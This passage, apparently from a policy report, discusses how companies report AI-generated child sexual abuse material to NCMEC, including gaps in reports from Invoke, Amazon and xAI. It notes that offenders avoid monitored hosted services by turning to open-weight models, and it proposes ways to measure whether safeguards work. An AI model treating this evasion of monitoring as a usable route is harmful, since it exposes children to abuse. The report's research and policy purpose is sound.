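Like Amazon and xAI, the AI company Invoke submitted reports that lacked key details. More than half of its 2025 reports did not contain enough information to work out where the offence had occurred. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

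The forum evidence suggests that monitoring and reporting deter some offenders from using hosted services, but not that these offenders make fewer images, because many use open-weight models instead. Cleaner training data and restrictions on release could affect future models, but the counts can't measure that effect because older models remain in use. The survey suggests that app stores are a simpler place to intervene against classmates' use of undressing apps.

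To measure whether a safeguard works, researchers would need to repeat the same count over time, for example by searching the same kinds of forum each year, and record which tool made each file when they can tell from the file. Hosted services would need to publish how many abusive requests they received, blocked and missed. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it is rebuilding its reporting system to allow more detailed entries about AI, but companies will still decide how much detail to provide.
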